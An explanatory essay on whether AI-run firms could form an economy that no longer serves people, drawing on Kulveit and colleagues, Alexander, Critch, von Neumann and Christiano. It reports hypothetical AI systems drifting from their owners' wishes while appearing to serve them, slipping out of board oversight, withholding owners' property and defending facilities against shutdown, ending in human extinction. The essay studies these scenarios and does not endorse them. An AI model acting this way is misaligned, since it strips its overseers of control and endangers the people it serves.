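# AI-run firms and an economy that no longer serves human needs

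## What ties production to human needs

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the management decisions, whoever owns it. Several writers on AI describe a future in which such firms become common, trade mostly with one another and perhaps end up with no owners. This would eventually lead to a decoupled economy, one whose output grows while the part that serves people shrinks towards nothing.

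Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that markets have served people fairly well so far, without anyone having to plan it, because production needed human workers and those workers spent their wages on things they wanted. If AI does the work instead, that reason no longer holds. Whether anything else would take its place is partly a political question and partly an accounting one, and the accounting is easier to work out first.

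### From a cup of coffee to national income

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as their example. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup almost anywhere because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting in their own interest, keep a long supply chain running.

Suppose a customer in that chain pays a café $4 for a cup of coffee. The café paid a roaster 60 cents for the beans in it, and the roaster paid a farm 20 cents for the same beans unroasted. The three sales add up to $4.80, but the coffee produced is worth only $4, because each price includes the one before it. Economists therefore treat the beans as intermediate goods, meaning goods and services that firms buy and use up in making something else. The customer's $4 is final demand, which is spending on goods for their own sake or as new capital. The farm and the roaster depend on that $4 even though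 they never meet the customer. If customers switch to tea, the café orders fewer beans, and so does the roaster.

Statisticians record the café's espresso machine as investment, or spending on new capital, because the café does not use it up right away. Investment is part of final demand. The US government's standard definition, which DatasetIQ (2026) reproduces, makes gross domestic product (GDP) the value of everything a country produces minus whatever it used up in production. Adding up household consumption, private investment, government purchases and net exports gives the same total. If the farm is in Colombia, American statisticians subtract its 20 cents as an import because the spending figures already include it, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Charting the Economy* (2026) explains. The cup then adds $3.80 to American GDP.

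Household consumption made up 68.0% of American GDP in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Center for Business and Economic Research's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Private investment was 17.5%, according to *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026) from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Government purchases were about 17.0%, based on FRED's *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment* (2026). These shares add up to more than 100% because imports exceeded exports by about 2.5% of GDP.

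A good can count as final demand without being made for a person. When an AI-run firm buys electricity to run its models, the electricity is an intermediate good, but when it builds a data centre, the data centre is final demand, just as a cup of coffee is. This hardly matters in the coffee trade, since the espresso machine is there to make coffee for somebody. Whether investment always has to end in a human customer is disputed.

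Every dollar of this spending is also somebody's income. Treasury & Risk (2026), a corporate-finance publication, describes GDP as a measure of spending and gross domestic income as a measure of what people and firms earned from the same output. The two should match, but in practice they differ because statisticians estimate them from different data. In the third quarter of 2025, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% and gross domestic income at 2.4%.

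The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. If the café and the roaster divided their $3.80 the way the American economy as a whole divides its income, a little over $2 would go to the people who roasted, brewed and served the coffee, and most of the rest would go to the owners of the businesses, the machines and the building.

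### Three ties

People are connected to production in three ways. They do the work, they buy the output and they own the firms.

Workers influence what firms produce because firms have to offer terms they will accept. Workers can strike, quit or stay out of an industry they find shameful. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a harmful industry would lose little from such a refusal if it could use competent AI instead. Employers also need staff who are fed, healthy and able to read, so keeping people that way is profitable even if nobody intends to help them, and governments that want a strong economy have a reason to pay for schools.

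Buying steers production more directly, because a firm that makes things nobody wants runs out of money. People sometimes use this power on purpose, as in a boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters far more in millions of ordinary purchases, which determine what gets made even though hardly any of the buyers are trying to influence production.

Shareholders elect a company's directors and can sell the company or wind it up. They also decide, directly or through the directors, what happens to the profit. The reinvestment rate is the fraction of an owner's returns that goes back into capital. The rest is available to spend on consumption, such as cups of coffee. If owners raise their reinvestment rate, the economy makes more espresso machines and fewer espressos, at least for a while.

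Any of the three can weaken while the others hold. A retired couple who live on dividends are rentiers, people who live on income from property. They do no work, but they buy coffee and own shares. A barista with no savings works and buys but owns nothing. Consumer buying weakened relative to the economy during the Second World War. According to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), American consumer spending fell from 71.9% of GDP in 1939 to 48.4% in 1944. People still worked, and private owners still held most firms, but the government was buying a much larger share of the output.

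Still, the ties lean on one another, because people need an income before they can buy. A toy calculation makes this clearer. Take an economy with no government and no foreign trade, whose workers spend all they earn. Let *s* be the labour share, *h* the fraction of capital income that belongs to people, and *r* the reinvestment rate of those people. Any other capital income belongs to firms with no human owner, which plough all of it back. Household consumption, as a fraction of output, is then

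*s* + (1 − *s*) × *h* × (1 − *r*)

If the labour share is 0.6, people own all the capital, and they reinvest half of their returns, consumption is 0.8 of output. If the labour share drops to zero and nothing else changes, consumption falls to 0.5 of output. If the owners also reinvest nine tenths of their returns instead of half, it falls to 0.1. If half the capital income also goes to firms that no person owns, it falls to 0.05.

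Losing work does not by itself cut people off from production. How much they buy then depends on what they own and how much of the proceeds they spend. Governments could change that amount by taxing profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this, though they describe the redistribution required as unprecedented.

### The two American figures

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the present arrangement with US consumer spending, at about 70% of GDP, and the US labour share, at about 60%. They call the first "fairly stable" and say that the second has held "for over a century". These claims of stability are more doubtful than the levels, which are roughly right, although the labour share has since slipped further below 60%.

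The table shows the consumer-spending series beside the labour-share series they cite, using the updated version in FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026).

| Year | Labour share of GDP | Consumer spending as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| 1970 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| 1990 | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| 2000 | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| 2010 | 58.6% | 68.2% |
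| 2023 | 56.8% | 67.7% |

The labour-share series starts in 1950, so it cannot support a claim about a century. The series peaks in 1970 and is lowest in 2023. Consumer spending stayed near 60% of GDP from the early 1950s to about 1980 and has been at 67% or 68% only since the early 2000s.

The November issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a more recent figure for a narrower measure of the labour share: 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This measure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and leaves out government, nonprofits and households, so it does not show a further drop from the 56.8% in the table. The same series was at about 65% in the early 1950s, according to a chart by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site. Over the latest year it fell by 1.6%, or a little under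 one percentage point, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

Owners have done well over the same period. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8% in the four quarters to mid-2026, according to the September issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Profits vary widely from year to year, so this is weaker evidence than the long decline in the labour share.

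Most of the weakening of the first tie came before AI agents. About three quarters of the fall in the labour share since 1970 had happened by 2010, long before any firm could hand a job to an AI agent. Between 1970 and 2023, the labour share in the table fell by about eight points while consumer spending rose by about seven. That is possible because households also spend dividends, interest, rent, pensions, government benefits and borrowed money. The latest data look similar. In the third quarter of 2026, when the business labour share hit its low, consumer spending reached an annual rate of $22.3 trillion, about 6% more than a year earlier before adjusting for inflation, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026).

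Kulveit and colleagues expect household buying power to fall along with labour's share of income unless redistribution prevents it. When the US labour share fell by eight points over half a century, household buying power did not fall with it, given the benefits and pensions Americans already had. But most households still lived mainly on wages throughout that period, so it is limited evidence of what would happen if the labour share fell to zero.

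### Ownership and control

The third tie combines ownership, the legal claim on a firm's profits and votes, with control, the practical power to decide what the firm does. Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the two. A teacher with a pension fund may own small stakes in a thousand companies without controlling any of them.

Suppose a chain of cafés replaces its chief executive with an AI system. The system now runs the company from day to day, but the shareholders still collect the profit and can, on paper, dismiss it. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why the shareholders' power might weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that let AI decide, so owners would face pressure to stop checking. The work may also become too fast, too large and too complex for any person to follow, so owners who kept checking would learn little. Both are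 predictions about AI systems much more capable than those most firms use, and the paper supports them with reasoning rather than measurements.

Human ownership could also disappear. Kulveit and colleagues briefly mention that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. The business equivalent is a self-owned firm, whose profits and control belong to no human, directly or through other firms.

In the toy calculation, losing ownership and losing control have different effects. A self-owned firm lowers *h*, the fraction of capital income that belongs to people, while an AI-run firm with human shareholders does not change *h*. But whoever runs a company has considerable influence over how much profit it pays out and how much it keeps for expansion, so a loss of control can raise *r* even when people still own all the shares.

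### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues also separate two outcomes that talk of people "losing out" tends to run together.

Relative disempowerment means that people keep or increase their wealth but command a falling share of the economy. In the last result of the toy calculation, household consumption fell from 80% of output to 5%. If output had also grown a hundredfold, people would be consuming about six times as much as before. They would be richer than any previous generation but have very little say in what the economy was for. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall, because people could no longer direct most resources to ends they chose. Readers who care mainly about living standards may well find it tolerable.

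Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need to live, however rich the economy is. For example, a town's residents might be unable to pay for heating because data centres outbid them for power. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble getting land, energy and raw materials, as well as goods whose supply chains firms stop maintaining once human customers are too small a market. Other things could stay cheap. The researchers imagine people who have abundant entertainment but struggle to afford necessities.

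Whether the first condition turns into the second depends on whether the prices of the things people need rise faster than their incomes. People whose incomes grow sixfold are much richer if food prices hold steady, but they may not be able to afford enough food if farmland is scarce and its price rises a hundredfold along with the whole economy.

### The question and four answers to it

If production no longer requires people's work, will what they buy and own be enough to keep it serving their needs?

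One view is that production need not be tied to human needs, because AI-run firms could supply one another with everything they need and keep growing without selling to people. Another is that firms exist to earn money for their owners, so as long as those owners are human, production must eventually yield something humans want. A third is that competition will lawfully move wealth to whoever reinvests most, so owners who spend their returns on living well will hold a shrinking share of it. These three views mostly take property rights for granted, but writers disagree about whether law and custom would keep protecting people who own a great deal and contribute nothing.

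## The case that an AI economy could run without people

AI-run firms could carry on without human customers only if two conditions held. First, they would have to be able to form a self-sustaining loop, a group of firms that supply one another with all the inputs they need and can grow without selling to people. Second, ordinary business decisions would have to lead to such a loop. Most writers on the subject have concentrated on the second condition. Whether the loop is possible is an easier question, which a mathematician had mostly answered by 1932.

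### Land and Bostrom

The English philosopher Nick Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. In 1993 Land called capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from "enemy resources", meaning mankind, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a profile on the site Kritik Bakis. Oscar Tyler of Newcastle University finds roughly the same idea in Land's work, without the science fiction. In his reading, capitalism is a process that increasingly uses people to expand itself.

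In the interview *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê argues that competition forces producers to put the vast bulk of their profits into better means of production, because those who spend the money on themselves fall behind. Better machines start out as a way to get things people want, but under enough competition they become everyone's goal. Lê calls this a "means-ends reversal".

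Land agrees with most of this but doubts that it has to happen. He says politics can hold the process back and usually has, because governments spend the wealth capitalism produces on other projects. In his account, capitalism started in northern Italy because rival city states could not agree on anything, so an engineer could take an invention from one to another until somebody wanted the military advantage. Even the most fatalistic version of the argument therefore depends on rivals failing to coordinate. Land's *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* adds that events now move faster than societies can decide anything, which is a reason to expect them to fail.

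Land does not say in what order machines would replace workers, managers or customers. He does not object to the result, which an essay partly reproduced by Mind Matters (2026) describes as "something joyous" for him. Later writers have mostly kept his argument about competition without sharing his enthusiasm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a related end state in *Superintelligence* (2014), a society full of intricate technology but without any being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". If the AI systems in such a society could enjoy it, Bostrom's worry that nobody benefits would go away, but the economy would still not serve human beings.

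### The battery company

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander turned this into a story about business in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he describes as "inspired by" Land. In an ascended economy, activity has moved so far from human control that no connection between the two remains.

Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a program that searches for better battery designs, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent business algorithm. Each change raises profits, so a normal board might approve all of them.

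An investment fund run by an algorithm then replaces the human owners by buying the company. Alexander suggests that such a fund could beat Wall Street, partly because it has no managers taking fees. When he wrote, programmers had just built the DAO, a leaderless fund that allocated money by its members' votes, and he imagines someone combining that structure with a successful investing algorithm. If the fund's money comes from other algorithm-run funds and banks, there may be no human owners left.

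Human customers are replaced last, and the company now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. This is the weakest step in the story, because a firm saves money by dismissing a worker but gains nothing by getting rid of a paying customer. Machine customers would have to outgrow or outbid human ones, and it is not obvious where they would get the money.

Alexander recognizes this gap and thinks a loop without people would form only by accident, since the first firms had to sell to human beings, but he adds that "you only need one". He also suggests a slower route. If a hundred layers of suppliers separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer gets the next one's needs slightly wrong, the mine may end up doing something nobody wants. His example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders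 could exploit tiny delays in financial data. The traders would presumably make money, but it is less clear how anyone else would benefit.

### Steel and robots

Alexander's example of an accidental loop involves two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. He gives no quantities, so suppose that a robot mines 3 tonnes of steel before it wears out and that it takes 2 tonnes to build one. (Steel does not come out of the ground ready-made, but that doesn't matter here.)

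A hundred robots produce 300 tonnes of steel, which is enough to build 150 robots. Those produce 450 tonnes, enough for 225. The fleet grows by half each round without any person buying anything. The robot maker and the steel company can both profit if the price of a robot is between 2 and 3 tonnes of steel. At 2.5 tonnes, the robot maker uses 2 tonnes to build each robot and receives 2.5, while the steel company pays 2.5 and gets 3 from the robot's work. If the robots last more than a year, statisticians will count them as investment, so GDP will grow as well.

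Now suppose people take 100 tonnes each round for cars and bridges. That leaves 200 of the original 300 tonnes, enough for 100 robots. Growth stops, and the same fleet can supply people for as long as the ore lasts.

The outcome depends heavily on when people start taking their 100 tonnes a round. If they take nothing for one round and then start, the fleet grows from 150 robots to 175, then to about 213. After ten such rounds, nearly 3,000 robots are mining about 8,950 tonnes a round. People get roughly 1% of that, which is exactly as much steel as they had in the case without growth. This is relative disempowerment, and it happens without anyone taking anything away from them. To keep a fixed share, people would have to claim a fixed fraction of the output, and a claim of one third would stop growth whatever the size of the fleet.

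A loop like this is physically possible as long as each robot mines more steel than it takes to build a new one and there is ore left to mine. If each robot mined only 1.5 tonnes, 100 robots could build only 75 replacements. The dispute is over who receives the surplus, which here is the one tonne per robot left after the fleet has replaced itself. The fleet can keep replacing itself whether human shareholders take the surplus as a dividend, a government taxes it, or the companies use it to build more robots.

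### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Two goods are far too few. A mining robot needs motors, chips and electricity, and each of those needs other things. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case in a paper he first read at Princeton in 1932, which appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945).

His economy has any number of goods and any number of processes, each of which uses up some goods and produces others over one period. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the amount of good *j* that process *i* uses up, *b*ᵢⱼ the amount it produces, and *x*ᵢ the scale at which the economy runs the process. The whole economy can grow by a factor α each period if, for every good *j*,

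α × Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ ≤ Σᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ

In words, this period's output has to cover the inputs for a next period that is α times as large. A matching condition applies to prices, written *y*ⱼ, and to the interest factor β, which is one plus the interest rate. For every process *i*,

β × Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ ≥ Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ

so that no process earns more than the rate of interest. Firms drop any process that earns less, and any good in excess supply becomes free. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists, that α equals β, and that this is the fastest balanced growth the technology allows.

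In the steel example, if building robots takes one period and mining takes another, the economy grows by a factor of √1.5 each period, which is a growth rate of about 22%. The interest rate is the same. A robot costs √6 (about 2.45) tonnes of steel, and at that price both companies earn the same return.

Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that this model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. It treats workers' food as an input to production, like coal. If a cheaper process makes the same good without workers, firms stop using the process that has to feed them. Prices follow production costs regardless of anyone's preferences, as *Introducing Formalism in Economics* (2010) explains. This answers the objection that an economy without consumers would have no way to set prices.

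Von Neumann's model assumes that natural resources and labour can expand without limit, and that owners reinvest all income beyond the necessities of life. It therefore doesn't explain why owners would reinvest the surplus rather than consume it. He also notes that α, the economy's growth factor, may be less than one, because the available processes "may really be unproductive". The model shows that growth doesn't logically require human buyers, but it cannot show that any actual set of machines could do without human workers.

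One of his technical assumptions is that every good plays some part, however small, in every process. Without this assumption, the economy might break up into disconnected parts that could grow at different rates. A machine economy and a human economy with hardly any trade between them would be disconnected in this way, so the machine part could grow by half every year while the human part stood still.

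### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch also describes how an economy could come to run without people in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy", but his story begins with management software.

In the first version, technology companies sell tools that analyse a business and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, including some people management. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because they close deals faster that way, and a new kind of manufacturer uses robots to build almost anything they need. Critch calls the result a production web, which can run without outside inputs.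 One company in the web then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, robots and programs have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

Goods are cheap and plentiful at this stage, so people have little reason to complain. That also makes the web hard to stop in court, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and its facilities are too well defended to shut down.

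Critch then tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In a third version, banks automate to avoid being left behind, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter countries relax theirs. All three versions end the same way. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends towards the same outcome whoever carries out the individual steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In his stories, competitive pressure to produce drives the process. Fixing one company or one AI system would accomplish little, because a rival would do the same job.

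This improves on the battery company example, which seems to depend entirely on a particular chain of replacements, but it also relies heavily on competition. One commenter on Critch's post objects that he assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. Many markets do look like that. Critch's argument requires only some sectors to automate fully, but together those sectors must be able to supply everything the web uses, so a single lasting bottleneck would keep it dependent on outsiders.

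### Four incentives

Kulveit and colleagues give less narrative and more explanation of why firms would take each step. They list four incentives, starting with the competitive pressure that makes close human oversight a disadvantage.

AI labor is also easier to scale than human labor. Training a human expert takes years, and nobody can copy that expert. A firm that has one competent AI system can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power, at any hour and in any country. Investors who want fast growth will therefore prefer businesses that do not have to hire people.

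Gaps in regulation also give firms a financial reason to replace people with AI, even where a person would do the job equally well. Employers have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems come with few equivalent costs.

The fourth incentive, disinvestment from human skills, takes effect before AI can do the job. A student who expects software to take over translation will not spend five years learning to translate, and an agency with the same expectation will not train her. A few years later there are fewer good translators, so the agency has more reason to buy the software. The expectation is partly self-fulfilling, and it would reduce the supply of good translators even if the software turned out to be mediocre.

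All four explain why a firm would stop hiring people or asking for their approval, but not why it would stop selling to them. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that households lose their wages while AI systems command a growing share of resources, so firms turn to customers with more to spend. In the final stage they imagine, the economy builds vast computing infrastructure to perform calculations that no person understands and that serve no human purpose.

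They also warn against taking comfort from early results. In a simplified model they use as an illustration, the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, workers could predict very little about the next decade from a decade of good pay.

### Where the versions part

The writers disagree about whether anything has to go wrong with the AI systems themselves. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives come from training, are hard to discern, and turn out to conflict with human survival, though he mainly blames competition. Critics, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought this emphasis on competition drew attention away from the more important problem of what the AI systems are trying to do. Alexander's companies pursue shareholder value as instructed, but nobody has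 managed to program in the rest of human ethics.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires neither a plot nor a sudden jump in ability, and they argue that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), writing that the systems need not be misaligned, disobey, revolt or collude. But he adds an assumption that he thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave unstated: AI systems will increasingly operate outside any owner's practical control, because people who let them act freely will outcompete people who don't. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because owners who kept control could order the steel company to pay a dividend.

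The versions also disagree on whether AI systems must own anything. In Alexander's full version, robot companies belong to "robot capitalists". In Critch's slower stories, human boards stay in place but gradually lose all control over what the companies do. In a faster variant, autonomous programs earn a digital currency, and one buys controlling shares in property companies. Kulveit and colleagues allow for AI systems that own themselves, but their argument does not depend on such systems. The steel loop grows at the same rate whether the companies own themselves or have human shareholders who never take a dividend, so it does not resolve the disagreement.

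The outcomes described for people range from mild to fatal. Critch's stories end in human extinction, as machines use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Mowshowitz also thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction a plausible further step after people lose influence. That step needs a separate argument, because people could lose power relative to AIs and still be very rich. Alexander, for example, imagines people ordering glacier water from Pluto, at least for a while.

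Alexander does not expect the scenario he made famous. "I don't think the future will be like this," he writes near the end of the essay. He thought that a superintelligent AI would probably transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. His prediction assumes human-level AI, fast growth and no sudden explosion of intelligence. He takes these assumptions from *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulated human minds. Without the emulated people, Alexander says, those conditions would lead to something like the ascended economy.

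## The case that human buyers and owners keep the economy in line

Alexander also argued against his own scenario. In *Ascended Economy?* he starts with a world that has people but no companies. The first companies have to sell to people, because nobody else has any money. Later companies can sell to those companies, and others can supply them in turn, back to the companies that mine the raw materials. However long this chain gets, every firm in it depends on people wanting the final product.

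A steel company and a robot maker that served only each other would have trouble getting started, because somebody would have to pay for the first hundred robots, and an investor who expects no return has no reason to. Alexander concedes that a rich enough person could finance such a loop, but he can't see why anyone would want to. He may be dismissing the possibility too quickly, since Land finds the prospect joyous and some founders seem to enjoy growth for its own sake.

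Alexander allows for nonhuman customers on a small scale. A philanthropist might fund an automated charity that has a fixed preference for mathematical research, and it would have as much influence as its money could buy. If such entities held 0.1% of the money, the other 99.9% would still be spent according to human wishes.

The remaining possibility is that such an economy arises by accident. Alexander mentions two bidding programs that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Nobody intended that, but a listed price doesn't redirect steel or any other resource until somebody pays it.

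### Shareholders of last resort

Alexander reasons about ownership in the same way. One investment fund may own a company and another may own that fund, but the money originally came from people. He concludes that people should be "the stockholders of last resort", though he signals doubt by adding "(is this right?)".

Even when firms own most of one another's shares, the profits they pay out can still end up with people. Suppose firms own 99% of one another's shares and people own the remaining 1%. When the firms pay out $100 in profit, people receive $1 and other firms receive $99. If those firms pay out the $99 as well, people receive another 99 cents. If firms keep paying out what they receive, practically all of the $100 eventually reaches people.

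But it takes 69 rounds of payouts for people to receive the first $50, and any firm that keeps the money delays the rest. People would also have only 1% of the votes with which to object. If they sold that last 1% to the firms, the firms would own each other entirely. People would have been paid for their shares but would have no claim on later profits. Firms founded by people could therefore end up with no human owners, if the law allowed it.

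### A hundred layers

If Alexander is right that each layer of suppliers gets the next one's needs slightly wrong, the economy could fail to serve human needs even if every firm had a paying customer. If each of 100 layers passes on 99% of what the layer below it wants, about 37% of the original wants (0.99^100) get through all the layers. At 95% per layer, less than 1% do.

The calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors. A café that gets the wrong beans will complain, pay less or find another roaster. If buyers catch nine tenths of each error, every layer passes on 99.9% and about 90% survives the whole chain. Competition also helps, because a rival chain that halves the original error to 0.5% per layer delivers 61%, roughly two thirds more for the same money, and can easily undercut the first chain. Real chains may also be much shorter. With three layers, as in the coffee example,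 97% survives even if nobody complains.

Buyers only correct faults that they can see and that harm them. They have little reason to object if a supplier poisons a river somewhere else. They also wouldn't fix Alexander's floating trading platforms, because a trader who buys a head start of a few milliseconds gets what he paid for, even though his gain comes mostly from slower traders. Firms that serve their customers well at other people's expense therefore seem a more serious threat than small errors that build up through a hundred layers.

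### Christiano's question

Critch used similar arithmetic about AI systems in an exchange with Christiano below his essay on the production web. Even if a system is 99.99% faithful to its owners, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Whether the errors pile up depends on whether somebody is checking, and much of the two men's disagreement was about that.

Christiano pointed out that a company faithful to its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. He asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition might force firms to produce and save a great deal, but it doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds.

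Critch answered with a story about a board and its AI chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the directors can correct decisions they dislike. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. It may warn them that they will like the results less, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but the boards fail to reach a deal, partly, Critch suggests, because of antitrust law. He calls this a failure of bargaining between firms, because each AI is doing roughly what its board told it to do.

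Christiano didn't accept that description. In his view, a system is a standard example of misalignment if it keeps the directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want, or if it takes its owners' property and won't give it back unless they check on it every day. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work checking takes. If a small team can check the system in a couple of days, a board that skips the check has made an avoidable mistake. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system was probably already a long way from what its owners wanted.

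Critch's story explains why directors would stop approving decisions, but it doesn't really explain why shareholders would stop getting paid. A board could stop meeting and still leave a standing order to pay shareholders a tenth of the profit. Checking that the money has arrived takes a minute and doesn't slow the company down. The payments would stop only if the AI system disobeyed, which is Christiano's diagnosis, or if the shareholders cancelled the order so that their company could keep up with rivals that pay out nothing.

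The researcher Carl Shulman added that governments could step in. The United States, its allies and China account for a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI and computing industries, and they already regulate companies over matters much less serious than human extinction. He thought that if leaders' AI advisers were honest about where things were heading, the leaders would want to save at least themselves. Critch, who like Shulman was relying mostly on judgment, still saw at least a 10% chance this century that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

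Even if Christiano is right, a faithful company serves the people who own it. Someone without shares needs a different kind of protection.

### Missing customers

Many people think their role as consumers protects them from being replaced by AI. George Malandrakis, in *Peopleless economy?*, describes the usual reasoning that AI won't replace everyone because nobody would be left to buy anything and the economy would fall apart. He thinks this reasoning is plausible but wrong.

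In *The Dead Economy Theory* (2026), Owen McGrann agrees that the economy would collapse but doesn't expect that to stop companies from automating. He argues that when a company replaces workers with AI, its profits and share price go up. His example is the payments company Block, whose shares jumped 25% after it laid off nearly half its staff. Laid-off workers then spend less, so other businesses lose sales, and some of them automate to cut costs. Eventually the first company loses sales too, because its customers were other companies' workers.

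*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might do this knowingly. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same work for $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, which leaves their income $70 lower. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales.

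Each further job is harder to automate. With *s* for the saving per job, *ℓ* for the industry's lost sales, *N* for the number of firms and *k* for how quickly the difficulty rises, a firm acting alone automates a fraction

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

of its jobs. Firms that could agree to maximize their joint profits would stop at

(*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

With ten firms, the first fraction is 1.9 times the second. Every firm would choose the higher fraction even if it could predict exactly what its rivals would do, and both owners and workers would end up poorer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would remove the incentive.

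This is a good answer to anyone who expects firms to hold back for fear of losing customers, but it doesn't show that the economy would shrink. In the basic model every firm's output is fixed, so lower spending reduces prices but not production. The measure of loss counts wages and profits but leaves out what buyers gain from the lower prices. The basic model also assumes that owners buy nothing from the industry. Letting them buy something doesn't eliminate the excess automation, but it affects whether sales collapse.

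### Where the money goes

Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, described such a collapse in a scenario that unsettled stock markets in February 2026. As Fortune (2026) reported, Citrini reasoned that "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods", so layoffs and falling sales would reinforce each other, and nothing would naturally stop the cycle. Citrini called the result "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

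In national accounts, all output is somebody's income. Whoever receives it will probably spend it, as Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research replied to Citrini, according to Finviz, a stock-market site. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes a passage from the scenario in which firms put their record profits into more computing power. Building that capacity adds to final demand.

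Owners can also leave their money idle. If they neither spend it nor find anything to invest in, firms sell less and cut production, and GDP falls. Such a slump would require fairly unusual conditions.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so the island produces only the 200 items a day that the owners want, although its machines could produce 10,000.

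He then puts numbers on a larger economy. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. At a labour share of 60%, the average is 62 cents. People also spend 38 regardless of income, and at first there is no investment. Output is then

38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

Now AI cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. Average spending out of an extra dollar drops to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise the fixed part of spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output becomes

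40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

In Imas's model, the economy shrinks by almost half while its technology improves. But the result depends heavily on how much the owners spend. If they spent about 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20, output would stay at 100. Investment could also prevent the fall, but when Imas adds it to the model, it has to rise from 15% to more than half of output to do so.

Imas thinks GDP is unlikely to fall, because rich people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably respond before that happened. The investment firm Citadel similarly argues, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), that a lasting fall in demand would require near-total replacement of labour, no government help and almost no extra investment, among other things. In a June 2026 discussion with Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought it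 would be crazy for investors to have AI that can do everything and not want more data centres to run it on.

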